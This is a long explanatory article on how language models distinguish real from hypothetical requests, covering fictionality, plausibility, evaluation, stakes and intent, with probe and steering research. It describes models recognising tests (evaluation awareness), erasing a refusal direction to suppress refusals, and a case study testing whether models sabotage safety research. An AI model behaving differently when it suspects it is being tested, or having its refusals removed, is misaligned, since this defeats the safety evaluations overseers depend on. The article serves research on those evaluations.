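# Real versus hypothetical in language models: fictionality, plausibility, evaluation, stakes and intent

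## Five things that "real" can mean in a request to a language model

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers of chat assistants train these models further to carry out ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. They then run safety evaluations, in which they send the model harmful requests and count the refusals. The count is informative only if the model behaves about the same in ordinary use as in the test. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model treats a request as real or hypothetical, and whether that changes what it does.

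"Real" can refer to several properties of a request. Suppose a user asks for a forged reference letter in which a manager praises a job applicant who never worked for that manager. The job is cashier at an ordinary supermarket, and the user intends to send the letter. Each version below changes one thing about this case.

Suppose first that the letter belongs to a character in a novel the user is writing. The wording may stay the same, but nobody claims it is true. *Fictionality* is whether someone offers content as a story, role-play or other make-believe rather than as a claim about the world. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, draws a related distinction between sincere assertions and "performative" ones, which both parties know are not the speaker's own view. Performative assertions are a wider class than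 fiction because they also include persuasive essays and brainstorming.

*Plausibility* is how likely the described situation is to occur in the world as the model knows it. A request for a letter to a university on the Moon is implausible even if the letter isn't for a novel. A true account of an event that happened after the model's training data ends can therefore also be implausible by this measure. Models appear to contain information about plausibility, and *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) compares this information with human judgments of which events could happen.

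The third version returns to the supermarket but formats the prompt as an item from a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule. *Evaluation* is whether the interaction is used to test the model. A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it treats the interaction as a test, whether or not it is one. Researchers call this awareness verbalised when the model's written reasoning mentions a test, and unverbalised when only its internal activity or behaviour shows it.

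The fourth change, from a cashier's job to an anaesthetist's, raises the stakes. *Stakes* are the size of the good or harm that would follow from the model's action if the situation were as the prompt describes it. A forged reference for an anaesthetist at a hospital on the Moon therefore has high stakes, even though there are no real patients to harm.

The last sense is *intent*, which is what the user means to do with the answer. It is separate from how harmful the requested content is. Someone who trains recruiters to spot forgeries may want exactly the same letter as someone who plans to cheat with it.

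### Why none of the five implies another

Changing one thing at a time is harder than these versions suggest. A letter that stays inside a novel deceives no employer, so making the request fictional usually lowers the stakes too. But for any two of the five meanings, a request can be real in either sense without being real in the other.

| Pair | Cases that separate them |
|---|---|
| Fictionality, plausibility | A novel can turn on a forged letter to a supermarket. A user can ask in earnest for a letter to a lunar university. |
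| Fictionality, evaluation | A novelist at work is testing nothing. A benchmark item can ask for the forgery with no story around it. |
| Fictionality, stakes | A thriller can print a forged medical reference good enough for readers to copy. A genuine forgery for a dog-walking job risks little. |
| Fictionality, intent | A novelist can also mean to post her character's letter to an employer. A trainer can ask for a specimen with no story. |
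| Plausibility, evaluation | A tester can copy an ordinary user's request word for word. A joker with no test in mind can name the Moon. |
| Plausibility, stakes | A forged reference for a lunar surgeon would endanger patients if the hospital existed. One for a cashier is likely and minor. |
| Plausibility, intent | A user who wrongly thinks the lunar university exists can mean to cheat it. A trainer can build a specimen around a supermarket. |
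| Evaluation, stakes | Test items can concern cashiers. Paying users can ask about anaesthetists. |
| Evaluation, intent | A cheat can run a forgery benchmark to pick the best model for his purpose. A trainer's request is benign and no test. |
| Stakes, intent | A well-meaning trainer can lose a convincing anaesthetist's reference to a thief. A cheat can want a cashier's job. |

The ninth pair, evaluation and intent, is the closest, because testing a model is itself a purpose. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) defines evaluation awareness as reasoning about whether the user intends to test the model, so intent is part of the definition. The two remain distinct if "intent" means what happens to the answer afterwards. For example, a letter written for a test goes into a results file, while a letter requested by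 a cheat goes to an employer, and sometimes the same letter goes to both.

Developers who write rules for models also keep these considerations apart. Anthropic lists refusing to engage with clear fiction and hypotheticals as a fault of overcautious models. Its separate list of factors for weighing potential harms includes the probability that an action leads to harm and, as another entry, the severity and reversibility of that harm. It also warns that some users treat creative work as a shield, in which case the request is clearly fictional but the intent is bad. This guidance describes the behaviour Anthropic wants, and the company concedes that trained behaviour may fall short of it. It is not evidence about what goes on inside a model.

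### Fact, cue and representation

Each variable has three layers that are easy to confuse in arguments about realness: the fact, the cue and the model's representation. The fact might be that a user trains recruiters. The cue is the part of the prompt that points to the fact, such as the sentence "I train recruiters". The representation is whatever in the model's internal state varies with the fact. A model receives only cues. For intent, the cue and the fact can clearly differ, since anyone can type that sentence, and Anthropic accepts that Claude typically cannot verify what users claim about themselves.

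| Variable | The fact | A cue | What a representation would have to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictionality | Someone offers the letter as make-believe | "For chapter three of my novel" | Story against claim, whatever the wording |
| Plausibility | Such a situation could occur | The Moon in the address | Likelihood, and not odd vocabulary |
| Evaluation | Somebody is testing the model | Answer options A to D | Test against use, and not quiz layout against chat |
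| Stakes | How much harm the letter could do | The word "anaesthetist" | Size of harm, and not alarming words |
| Intent | What the user will do with the letter | "I train recruiters" | Different uses of the same letter |

A sign that a task is high-stakes can also be a sign that it is an evaluation. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at a British government institute placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They distinguished suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by features of the environment, such as fake-looking tool output. They argue that the first kind may be unavoidable, because many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet uses these models for. A well-informed model could therefore reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.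 They also counted remarks about being tested or manipulated separately from doubts that the model was really working inside Anthropic, which are closer to plausibility.

Unfamiliar content can also be mistaken for unreal content. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses two sets of statements that lack a truth value in the real world. One set is synthetic and new to any model. The other comes from existing fiction and includes invented cities, invented drugs and Dothraki words, much of which a model has probably seen in training. A model could treat the two sets quite differently, so an experimenter who used only one would not know whether the result was due to fictionality or novelty.

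### Activations, directions, probes and steering

To study representations, researchers have to look inside the model at its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. At every layer, or stage of computation, the model has a long list of these numbers for each token. One can picture the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A *direction* is a vector in that space that researchers take to stand for a concept.

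A toy model with two numbers per token illustrates the method. Suppose three harmful requests give the activations (4, 5), (5, 7) and (6, 6), and three harmless ones give (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2). The group means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and the difference between them is (3, 4). This vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so scaling it to length one gives (0.6, 0.8).

A *probe* is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains to read a property from activations. The simplest version multiplies each activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The harmful request at (5, 7) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.6, and the harmless one at (2, 1) scores 2.0. The average score is 7.8 for the harmful group and 2.8 for the harmless one, and a cut-off of 5.3, halfway between them, sorts all six requests correctly.

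*Steering* means changing the model's activations or weights along a direction to see how its behaviour changes. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless request at (2, 1) moves it to (5, 5), which scores 7.0 and is among the harmful requests. An experimenter can also erase a direction. Subtracting 8.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 7) leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which scores zero.

Suppose, in the same example, that the first number tracks harmfulness, the second tracks how much a prompt looks like a test, and all the harmful prompts came from a benchmark. The difference between the means is still (3, 4), but it now contains more "test" than "harm", and adding it increases both. Looking like a test is a *confound* here, a second variable that changes along with the one under study and could explain the result. Only a better choice of prompts can reveal a confound, because the subtraction gives no sign of one.

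Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. At every layer and at several token positions just after the instruction, they computed the difference between the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They kept the difference direction that worked best in validation tests. Erasing that direction throughout the model sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

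The *refusal direction* is a direction whose strength affects whether a chat model declines a request, and it is named for that effect. Arditi and colleagues built the vector by contrasting harmful instructions with harmless ones, rather than refused instructions with answered ones, so its origin alone does not show whether it represents "this is harmful", "decline", or some blend of the two.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline or tends to decline, including hate speech, requests beyond its abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. The paper compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the model Gemma-2-9B-IT, the typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, or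 angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Yet steering along any of the directions had nearly the same result, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Mostly, only the style of the refusal differed. Erasing the safety direction was more selective, since refusal rates on prompts unrelated to safety were still roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Directions can therefore be geometrically distinct but have almost the same effect when used for steering, which is one reason to define "separable" whenever the term is used.

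### What a probe score shows

A probe's success at classifying prompts does not by itself show that the model knows the difference between them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts (those from ordinary use) in all six models studied. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The paper interprets this to mean that the models maintain an internal distinction between evaluation and deployment.

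Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a two-by-two design to separate whether a prompt is a test from whether it looks like one. The design varied context (test item or user request) and format (rigid benchmark template or free text). She first trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, on benchmark questions against user chats, where context and format go together. The probe recognised 98.8% of the benchmark questions. It also classified as "evaluation" 94.5% of the user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and it caught none of the test items in conversational form. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without the template, had almost no effect, so the probe had learned to detect the quiz format.

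Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four groups together, so that format no longer predicted the label. Its error on the rewritten user requests fell to 7.2%, and it classified every conversational test item correctly. She concludes that a probe can learn context when format doesn't predict the label. That conclusion may be too strong, because all the conversational test items were opening turns from a single dialogue dataset that also supplied training examples. The probe could have classified them all correctly just by recognising the dataset. Her first result is better supported, although it comes from one fairly small model.

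Even a clean probe supports only a limited claim. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) lowered a probe's score for unverbalised evaluation awareness by intervening on selected neurons. They add that interpreting the drop as reduced awareness requires assuming that the probe captures awareness and that the model represents awareness linearly in activation space.

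Words such as "representation", "belief" and "awareness" are functional throughout this literature. To say that a model represents high stakes is to say that some internal state varies with the stakes and, on the stricter usage, that changing this state changes the output. Abdelnabi and Salem note that they use "aware" loosely, for what the model's responses suggest, and intend no analogy with human awareness. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) gives an idea of how thin the functional sense can be. The experimenters ask whether some entity is real or fictional, begin the answer with "It is", and read the probabilities of the next word:

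p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

If "real" has probability 0.06 and "fictional" 0.02, then p is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75, which counts as the model's probability that the entity is real. This measure is usable only for the narrow question of whether the entity exists. Neither p nor any probe or steering experiment settles whether the model believes anything in the sense that a person does.

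### Five variables or one

A *real-versus-hypothetical contrast* is an experimental comparison between prompts labelled real and prompts labelled hypothetical, whatever actually differs between them. Abdelnabi and Salem pair harmful requests that name a realistic web address with the same requests naming an obvious mock-up. Similarly, sending the forged letter to an employer at a ".example" address would make the employer less plausible, the prompt look more like a test, less harm seem likely to follow, and the user look more like somebody trying out software. If the model then complies more often, the experiment shows that at least one of these differences matters, but not which ones. The thesis that the phrase "real versus hypothetical" combines at least five variables is primarily a claim about what such results can prove.

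The opposing thesis is that the five facts matter to a model because each bears on whether the action will have real consequences, and that a model may well represent whether it will and little else. The ten pairs in the table show that the five facts are independent, but they do not refute this thesis about representation, because a model could still compress five independent facts into one number.

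A rough version of that number is expected harm, p × h, where p is the probability that some employer relies on the letter and h is the harm if one does. A novel, a lunar address, a test and a training course all lower p, while replacing the anaesthetist with a cashier lowers h. A cashier's letter with p = 0.5 and h = 2 has an expected harm of 1, and so does an anaesthetist's letter, very probably meant for a novel, with p = 0.01 and h = 100. If the model tracks only the product, any probe for consequences should give the same reading for both requests, and the model should respond to them in the same way. If it tracks the variables separately, it can represent one request as fiction with high stakes and the other as an ordinary small fraud, and it may refuse only one of them. A model might also keep the five variables separate in its earlier layers and combine them later, so the result would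 depend on which layers the experimenter examines.

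## Fictionality: content offered as make-believe

Moving the forged reference letter into a novel tends to lower p, the chance that an employer relies on it, but does not always do so. The letter is fiction because of how its writer offers it to readers, and an employer who receives it in the post may not know how it was offered. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about what kind of offer makes something fiction.

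### Four accounts of fiction

According to *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (Searle, 1975), someone who asserts something commits to its truth, must be able to give evidence for it, and is insincere if they do not believe it. Searle compared a *New York Times* report with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a lieutenant potters about a Dublin garden in 1916. Both writers use words in their ordinary meanings, but only the reporter has to answer for breaking these rules. Searle argued that Murdoch pretends to assert, without meaning to deceive anyone, and that a shared convention suspends the usual commitments. She really does write the sentences, just as someone who pretends to hit a person really does swing an arm. Since the same sentences could appear in a serious report, Searle concluded that the author's intention identifies a text as fiction, rather than any property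 of the text itself.

Novelists sometimes mean what they write. Searle raised this apparent counterexample himself, citing the first line of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, which he took to be a genuine assertion by Tolstoy. He replied by distinguishing works of fiction from fictional discourse. A work of fiction, such as a novel, need not consist entirely of fictional discourse.

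Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, asked what makes something true within a story. He considered the possible worlds in which somebody tells the same story as known fact. Something is true in the story if it holds in whichever of these worlds differ least from the actual world, or from the world as the author's community believed it to be. Sherlock Holmes therefore has a liver, though no story mentions it. Lewis was not defining fiction, but he assumed that a storyteller pretends to tell the truth about things he knows.

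Saul Kripke objected that a story might come true by accident and still be fiction. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, replied that the telling is part of the story. A real detective might by chance have done everything Holmes does, but the storyteller would still not have known about it.

Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) counts a work as fiction if its function is to be a prop in a game of make-believe, as a tree stump can be a bear in a children's game (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Fiction*, 2019). Such a work prescribes that its readers imagine what it describes. Critics objected that vivid histories do this too. Walton accepted that his definition counts them as fiction, and replied that the ordinary distinction between fiction and nonfiction is only "a rough everyday classification" that needs refining. His reply is consistent, but his category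 is too wide for sorting requests to a chatbot because it could include a vividly written accident report.

In *The Nature of Fiction* (1990), Gregory Currie returned to defining fiction by the author's intention. He noted that pretending to assert something is not enough to make fiction, because mimics and ironists do that too. On his account, the author must intend readers to make-believe the content, and to do so because they recognise that intention. If the work is true, that must be by accident. Historical novels are an awkward case because much of their content is deliberately true. Currie answered that his account applies first to individual statements, and that most novels are "a patchwork of fiction-making and assertion".

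The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus among these views. Defining fictional content as content that someone offers as make-believe is closest to Currie's view, because whether content is offered as make-believe can change from one sentence to the next.

### Lies and suppositions

Whether a text is false is a poor guide to whether it is fiction. A physics textbook with a mistake in it is still nonfiction, and a novel is still fiction if its invented scenes happen to match real events. According to Searle, a liar breaks the rules of assertion, while a novelist invokes a convention that suspends them. So the same forged letter is a lie when a cheat sends it and fiction when it appears in a novel.

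Supposition is harder to separate from make-believe. Consider the question "Suppose a hospital never checks references. Would a forged letter get an unqualified anaesthetist hired?" The speaker doesn't claim that such a hospital exists. Nicholas Wolterstorff held that storytellers merely offer propositions for consideration, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that scientists do the same with speculative theories. Lewis treated supposition and fiction alike, calling a philosopher's example "just a concise bit of fiction".

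Searle also supplied a test that separates fiction from supposition. What a speaker is committed to depends on what would count as a mistake. Murdoch made no mistake if the lieutenant in Dublin never existed. But someone who answers the hospital question with "Yes, and nobody would notice for months" is mistaken if colleagues would spot an untrained anaesthetist within an hour. The premise is hypothetical, but the answer is a sincere claim about what would follow from it. An experiment that labels both "suppose that" and "in my novel" prompts "hypothetical" therefore mixes requests for a real answer with requests for a story.

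### Three hard cases

The first hard case is a true historical sentence in a novel, such as a statement in *War and Peace* that Napoleon invaded Russia. Searle holds that the novel refers to the real Russia and the real war, so Tolstoy would be mistaken if he got either wrong. Currie could treat the sentence as an assertion within the fiction. Walton holds that readers are supposed to imagine it, whether or not they also believe it, and Lewis counts it as true both in the story and outside it. They disagree about whether the sentence is fictional, but all of them can accept that it is true.

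In the second, a forger in a thriller explains how to get a fake letter past a personnel department, and the method works. The passage can be fiction under all four accounts, and none of them gives a reason why the method should stop working. Lewis describes how readers can learn the truth about general questions by working out what is true in a story, if they and the author share an understanding that the story will not depart from the truth on those questions. Crime novels with accurate forensic detail depend on such an understanding. Lewis adds that the author may be wrong, or may want to deceive readers who rely on it.

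The third case is a role-play whose output is used outside the conversation. A user asks a model to play a manager and write a reference, then emails the result to a hospital. Searle distinguished pretending to be Nixon in a game of charades from pretending to be Nixon to fool the Secret Service. Sending the letter moves it from the first kind of pretence to the second, even though its wording stays the same. On Currie's account, the email is no longer a fictive utterance, since the user does not want the hospital to recognise any make-believe. In a similar case, the journalist Janet Cooke published a largely invented article, "Jimmy's World", in the *Washington Post* in 1980 and won a Pulitzer Prize that she later returned. The article misled its readers whether or not it counts as fiction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records as a matter of dispute. Harry Deutsch says that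 it is fiction because Cooke made it up, while accounts based on assertion imply that it is not, because she presented it as fact.

Whether the frame is fictional is therefore a separate question from whether the output has the same effects outside the frame. The frame is an understanding between a writer and an intended audience, while the effects depend on who else gets the text and how it works. A forged letter works by being believed, so the fictional frame gives some protection, but only while everyone who reads the letter knows it comes from a novel. The frame gives almost no protection against a working procedure. A reader who knows that the forger in a novel is invented can still follow his instructions and get the same result as someone who found them in a manual.

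The problem is sharper when a model can act through software tools. If the model "sends" the letter as part of a role-play and the email tool is live, the hospital actually receives it.

### Truth probes during role-play

To keep track of fiction, a reader has to know what is true in the story without acting on it as fact. One psychological theory, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that people pretend by keeping two separate stores of information, a "reality model" of how things are and a "pretend model" of how they are in the game. In the closest test for language models, researchers train a truth probe on a model's activations for plain true and false statements, then apply it during role-play to see whether the model still keeps track of the facts.

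Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied 15 historical personas, including Darwin, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, and repeated key experiments in the smaller Qwen 3 8B. For each persona they generated false statements that the person would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They rescaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 in-character answers per persona made it identify as the character in 98.4% of responses, but raised the score of the false statements that the person would have accepted by only 0.05. When the experimenters presented one of these statements as the model's own and then challenged it, the model stood by it 14.2% of the time, against 64.9% for true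 statements that the person would also have accepted.

Under a persona prompt, the probe's scores fell less for false statements that the character would have endorsed than for the matched statements, and this held for all 15 personas. Sturgeon and colleagues call this a small selective shift, far too small to give the beliefs scores like those of true statements. Heavier training had a larger effect. After training on a written account of the character's worldview and on the character's reflections about itself, Llama defended the period's false beliefs 62% of the time, and the probe score of those beliefs rose by about 0.12. It also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. A model can evidently go from playing a character to something closer to adopting the character's views, and a reader may not be able to tell which has happened from the transcript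 alone.

Genre probably doesn't explain these results, because both sets of statements are short, plain, false and about the same topics. Likelihood is a better candidate, since text by or about Victorian physicists often mentions the aether and a Darwin prompt may therefore make the statement about it more likely. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track likelihood or coherence. They found that a direction for "the persona would endorse this" was almost at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), which is evidence against the truth probe having learned endorsement but does not rule out likelihood. They also put the probed statements in the user's turn, so the probe was not tested on the model's own pretended assertions.

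von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, probed answers that the models wrote themselves. They collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, some from the ordinary assistant and some from 15 personas who contradict established facts. Five of the personas came from fiction, including a wizard from Harry Potter and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, whom the experimenters asked whether British law permits only one political party.

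Von Klinski and colleagues labelled an answer a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently says, even when it suited the role. Searle would reject that label, because a user who asked the model to play a Party member has not been deceived. The researchers justify it on the grounds that users see the same incorrect content whatever the model's reason for producing it. By design, the labels therefore make no exception for role-play, and neither does any probe that scores well against them.

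In the original data, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The experimenters removed that clue by placing both answers after the same persona prompt. They also built a test in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The scores below are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score under 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

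| What the probe was trained on | Answers under their own prompts | Both answers under the persona prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays with a motive to lie or be truthful | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
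| Statements plus wrong answers given under instruction (the new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column suggests that the older probes failed because they had learned to associate truth with following the prompt, which in a role-play means staying in character. A probe like the fourth, which ranks the persona's false answers above the true ones, may be measuring how well an answer fits the role. Because von Klinski and colleagues designed the new probe's training data to break that association, its perfect score in the last column is expected. Its score of 0.976 under the persona prompt is better evidence that the facts remain readable while the model plays a part.

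Style could still account for some of that score. Even with the same prompt, the true answers keep the assistant's measured voice, with its appeals to evidence and expert consensus, while the false ones keep the persona's. The new probe was trained without persona examples, which weakens this explanation. A better control would have the conspiracy theorist state correct facts in his excited manner. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the paper's tests for confounds, but only 0.171 when both answers shared the persona prompt.

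The fictional personas were the hardest for the new probe in Llama and both Gemma models. The models may partly represent "true in *1984*" alongside "true", so that the Party member's answer reads as less false than a flat-earther's. The questions about fictional worlds may also just be unusual.

### What holds inside the story

Role-play in these experiments is brief, and longer exchanges can have a larger effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) finds that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Facts relevant to the conversation may change, while generic ones mostly do not. The paper describes this as consistent with the model playing a role that the conversation suggests. If so, a probe fitted to ordinary statements could end up detecting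 what is true within the role, and results from a one-question role-play might not hold in a long one.

*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) bears on a simpler ability, noticing when a passage contradicts the text before it. Linear probes on Gemma-2-9B detected such passages in news summaries with an F1 of 0.98 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). On ContraTales, a synthetic set of contradictions, probes scored 0.70 on the same model and 0.84 on the 27-billion-parameter version. Quirks of wording in the faulty summaries could have raised the news score, and ContraTales may also be harder. Readers need this ability for both fiction and news, so detecting contradictions doesn't distinguish one from the other. It also covers only what the text states, and on Lewis's account most of what is true in a story, such as that Holmes has a liver, is never stated.

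A model can also have information that something is unreal without it having much influence on the answer. *Shared Imagination* (2024) gave models questions about invented concepts, with an extra option saying that the concept did not exist. The models chose that option much less often than they recognised a concept as invented when asked directly. This result comes from 2024 models, and it concerns non-existence more than fictionality, because the material was fabricated but not offered as a story.

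### Separating fiction from its style

A probe trained to separate fiction from fact would face a confound that the truth probes mostly avoid, because novels and encyclopedias use different words. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared two versions of BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words. One was trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and a collection of novels, each with 2 billion words of text. The version trained on novels was better at predicting words like "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles. A probe could therefore tell novels from encyclopedia entries using only pronouns and conditionals, without detecting whether a text is offered as make-believe.

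*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* controls for style by putting its fictional statements in the same sentence templates as its true, false and synthetic ones, including the negated forms. The invented words still differ from real ones. The templates also leave out any framing that would present a statement as part of a story, so a sentence that places a city from a novel in a certain country has fictional content but reads as a plain assertion.

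Devbunova's two-by-two design for evaluation prompts suggests how to keep both. An experimenter would vary the frame and the style independently, writing each invented story and each true account once like a novel and once like a report. Both mixed combinations already exist in literature. Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood* is non-fiction written with a novel's techniques, and Nabokov's *Pale Fire* is a novel in the form of a poem with scholarly notes. The experiment would need new texts, though, because a model has probably been trained on many texts that identify which of these two books is the novel.

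## Plausibility: whether the situation could occur

Even if the forged reference belongs to a novel, its contents may be likely or unlikely, and we can judge this for the event, the situation and the materials. The *event* is the simplest to judge. Managers write references every day, and some of them lie. The *situation* includes everything around the event, such as who is asking, why, and what else is going on. Suppose a hospital uses a language model as a hiring assistant, and the assistant receives the forged letter along with a written admission that nobody checks references and a threat to replace the assistant if it raises the matter. Any one of these could happen, but they would rarely happen together. The *materials* are the details through which the model learns about the situation, such as names, file paths and email formats. An ordinary job application looks odd if it comes from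 "Hospital Company" and sits in a folder called "/path/to/directory".

Researchers use "plausible" and "realistic" for all three levels. For *ManagerBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for autonomous models, human raters judged whether the situation in each scenario could reasonably happen, ignoring the options open to the model. Their instructions gave the example of an app that delivers meals by drone within ten minutes, which counts as plausible even if few such services exist yet. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), scenarios lose marks for "scenario realism" if they contain generic names like "Tech Company", convenient coincidences, premises that couldn't exist or signs of a test. A low score could therefore come from any of the three levels, or from test cues that have little to do with plausibility.

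### Four categories of event

The most careful definitions concern single events. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 items for *Shades of Zero* that each begin with an everyday activity and end in one of four ways.

| Beginning | Probable | Improbable | Impossible | Inconceivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking a cake inside | an oven | an airfryer | a freezer | a sigh |
| Chilling a drink using | ice | snow | fire | yesterday |
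| Washing your hair with | shampoo | detergent | a rainbow | applause |

A probable event is common, while an improbable one is possible but uncommon. An impossible event breaks a law of nature, though it could happen in a world with different laws. Baking in a freezer is impossible, for example, but a wizard in a novel could do it. An inconceivable event couldn't happen in any world, because its description makes no sense. These are called *modal categories* because they concern what could or could not happen. They are coarse, since "improbable" covers both a cake baked in an airfryer and a university on the Moon, which would break no law of nature.

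When 149 American participants sorted the descriptions, their answers closely matched the intended categories. In a second experiment, people rated how likely each event was from 0 to 100. The ratings did not distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones, as both scored near zero. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple theory in which people sort events by setting thresholds on a single scale of likelihood, with impossible events at, for example, one in a million and inconceivable ones at one in a trillion. The rating scale may partly explain the result, since both of those numbers round to zero out of 100. Hu and colleagues leave open whether impossible and inconceivable events differ in kind or in degree.

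An event can be implausible without being physically impossible. *STRIVE* (2026), a study of graded plausibility, requires every implausible event in its items to come from a mismatch between a person's social role and the action. It excludes actions the person is physically unable to do, such as an infant lifting heavy equipment. By this rule, a schoolchild signing a hospital reference is implausible, although the child is physically able to sign it. Most requests to a chatbot that seem implausible are probably of this kind.

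### Vectors between the categories

*Is This Just Fantasy?* looked for the four categories in the activations of 11 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers took pairs of sentences from the *Shades of Zero* items, such as one about baking a cake in an oven and one about baking it in a freezer. They ran the model on each sentence separately and recorded its activations at the final full stop, by which point it has processed the whole sentence. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences over all *n* pairs for those two categories:

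v = (1/n) × Σ (activations for the probable sentence − activations for the impossible one)

The result is a *modal difference vector*. The four categories form six pairs, so each model has six vectors. To choose a layer for each vector, the researchers split the sentence pairs into five parts, built the vector from four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. They kept the layer with the best accuracy and rebuilt the vector from all the sentence pairs.

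To classify a new pair of sentences, they used v as a probe and checked which sentence scored higher. Because this is a forced choice between two sentences, guessing would be right half the time. The comparison shows which sentence is closer to "probable", but it doesn't set a cut-off for judging a sentence on its own.

To check whether the vectors worked on more than sentences about cakes and freezers, the researchers tried them on three other datasets. One included biological impossibilities, such as someone about to be born with two wings. Another contained pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The third paired an inconceivable sentence whose words go together (a microscope funds scientific research) with an improbable one whose words do not (a traveller funds it), so that relying on word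 association would give the wrong answer.

For the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat the obvious alternative of comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences as text. The trap caused systematic errors with text probability, presumably because "microscope" often appears near "research", but not with the vectors. In smaller models the results were mixed, and text probability was better at telling probable sentences from inconceivable ones. The vectors therefore contain information beyond how expected the words are, at least in the larger models.

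The distinctions also appeared in a consistent order as models got larger, as training progressed, and from early layers to later ones. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones.

People don't always agree with the official labels, so the study also tried to predict what share of people would choose each category for a given sentence. It scored every sentence on three of the vectors, then predicted each sentence's shares from its scores, using a regression fitted to the other sentences. In one dataset, participants said whether an event was possible or impossible. The study gives these examples for the model Gemma-2-9B.

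| Event | People who said "possible" | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from text probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Five hours without sleep | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Five days without sleep | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Five years without sleep | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors even give a middling prediction for five days without sleep, on which people were split. These cases are illustrative, but the vectors also matched human answers better than text probability did across all the datasets. However, the regression was fitted to human answers, so it shows that the activations contain the information but not whether the model uses it.

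Steering provides some evidence that models use these vectors. Adding the vectors to two small models while they completed 30 sentence openings made the completions stranger. Gemma-2-2B normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon", but with the "impossible" vector it produced "new song" and "snake". The researchers measured success by how surprising the new words were to the unsteered model. Surprise was lowest with the "improbable" vector, higher with "impossible" and highest with "inconceivable". However, disrupting a model in almost any way would make its words more surprising, and the experiment did not compare the vectors with random ones of the same length. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

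Each of these sentences describes a single event in a few words. A model that puts "stay awake for five years" near the impossible end may still have no comparable measure of plausibility for a long scenario in which each event is ordinary.

### Task plausibility and scenario realism

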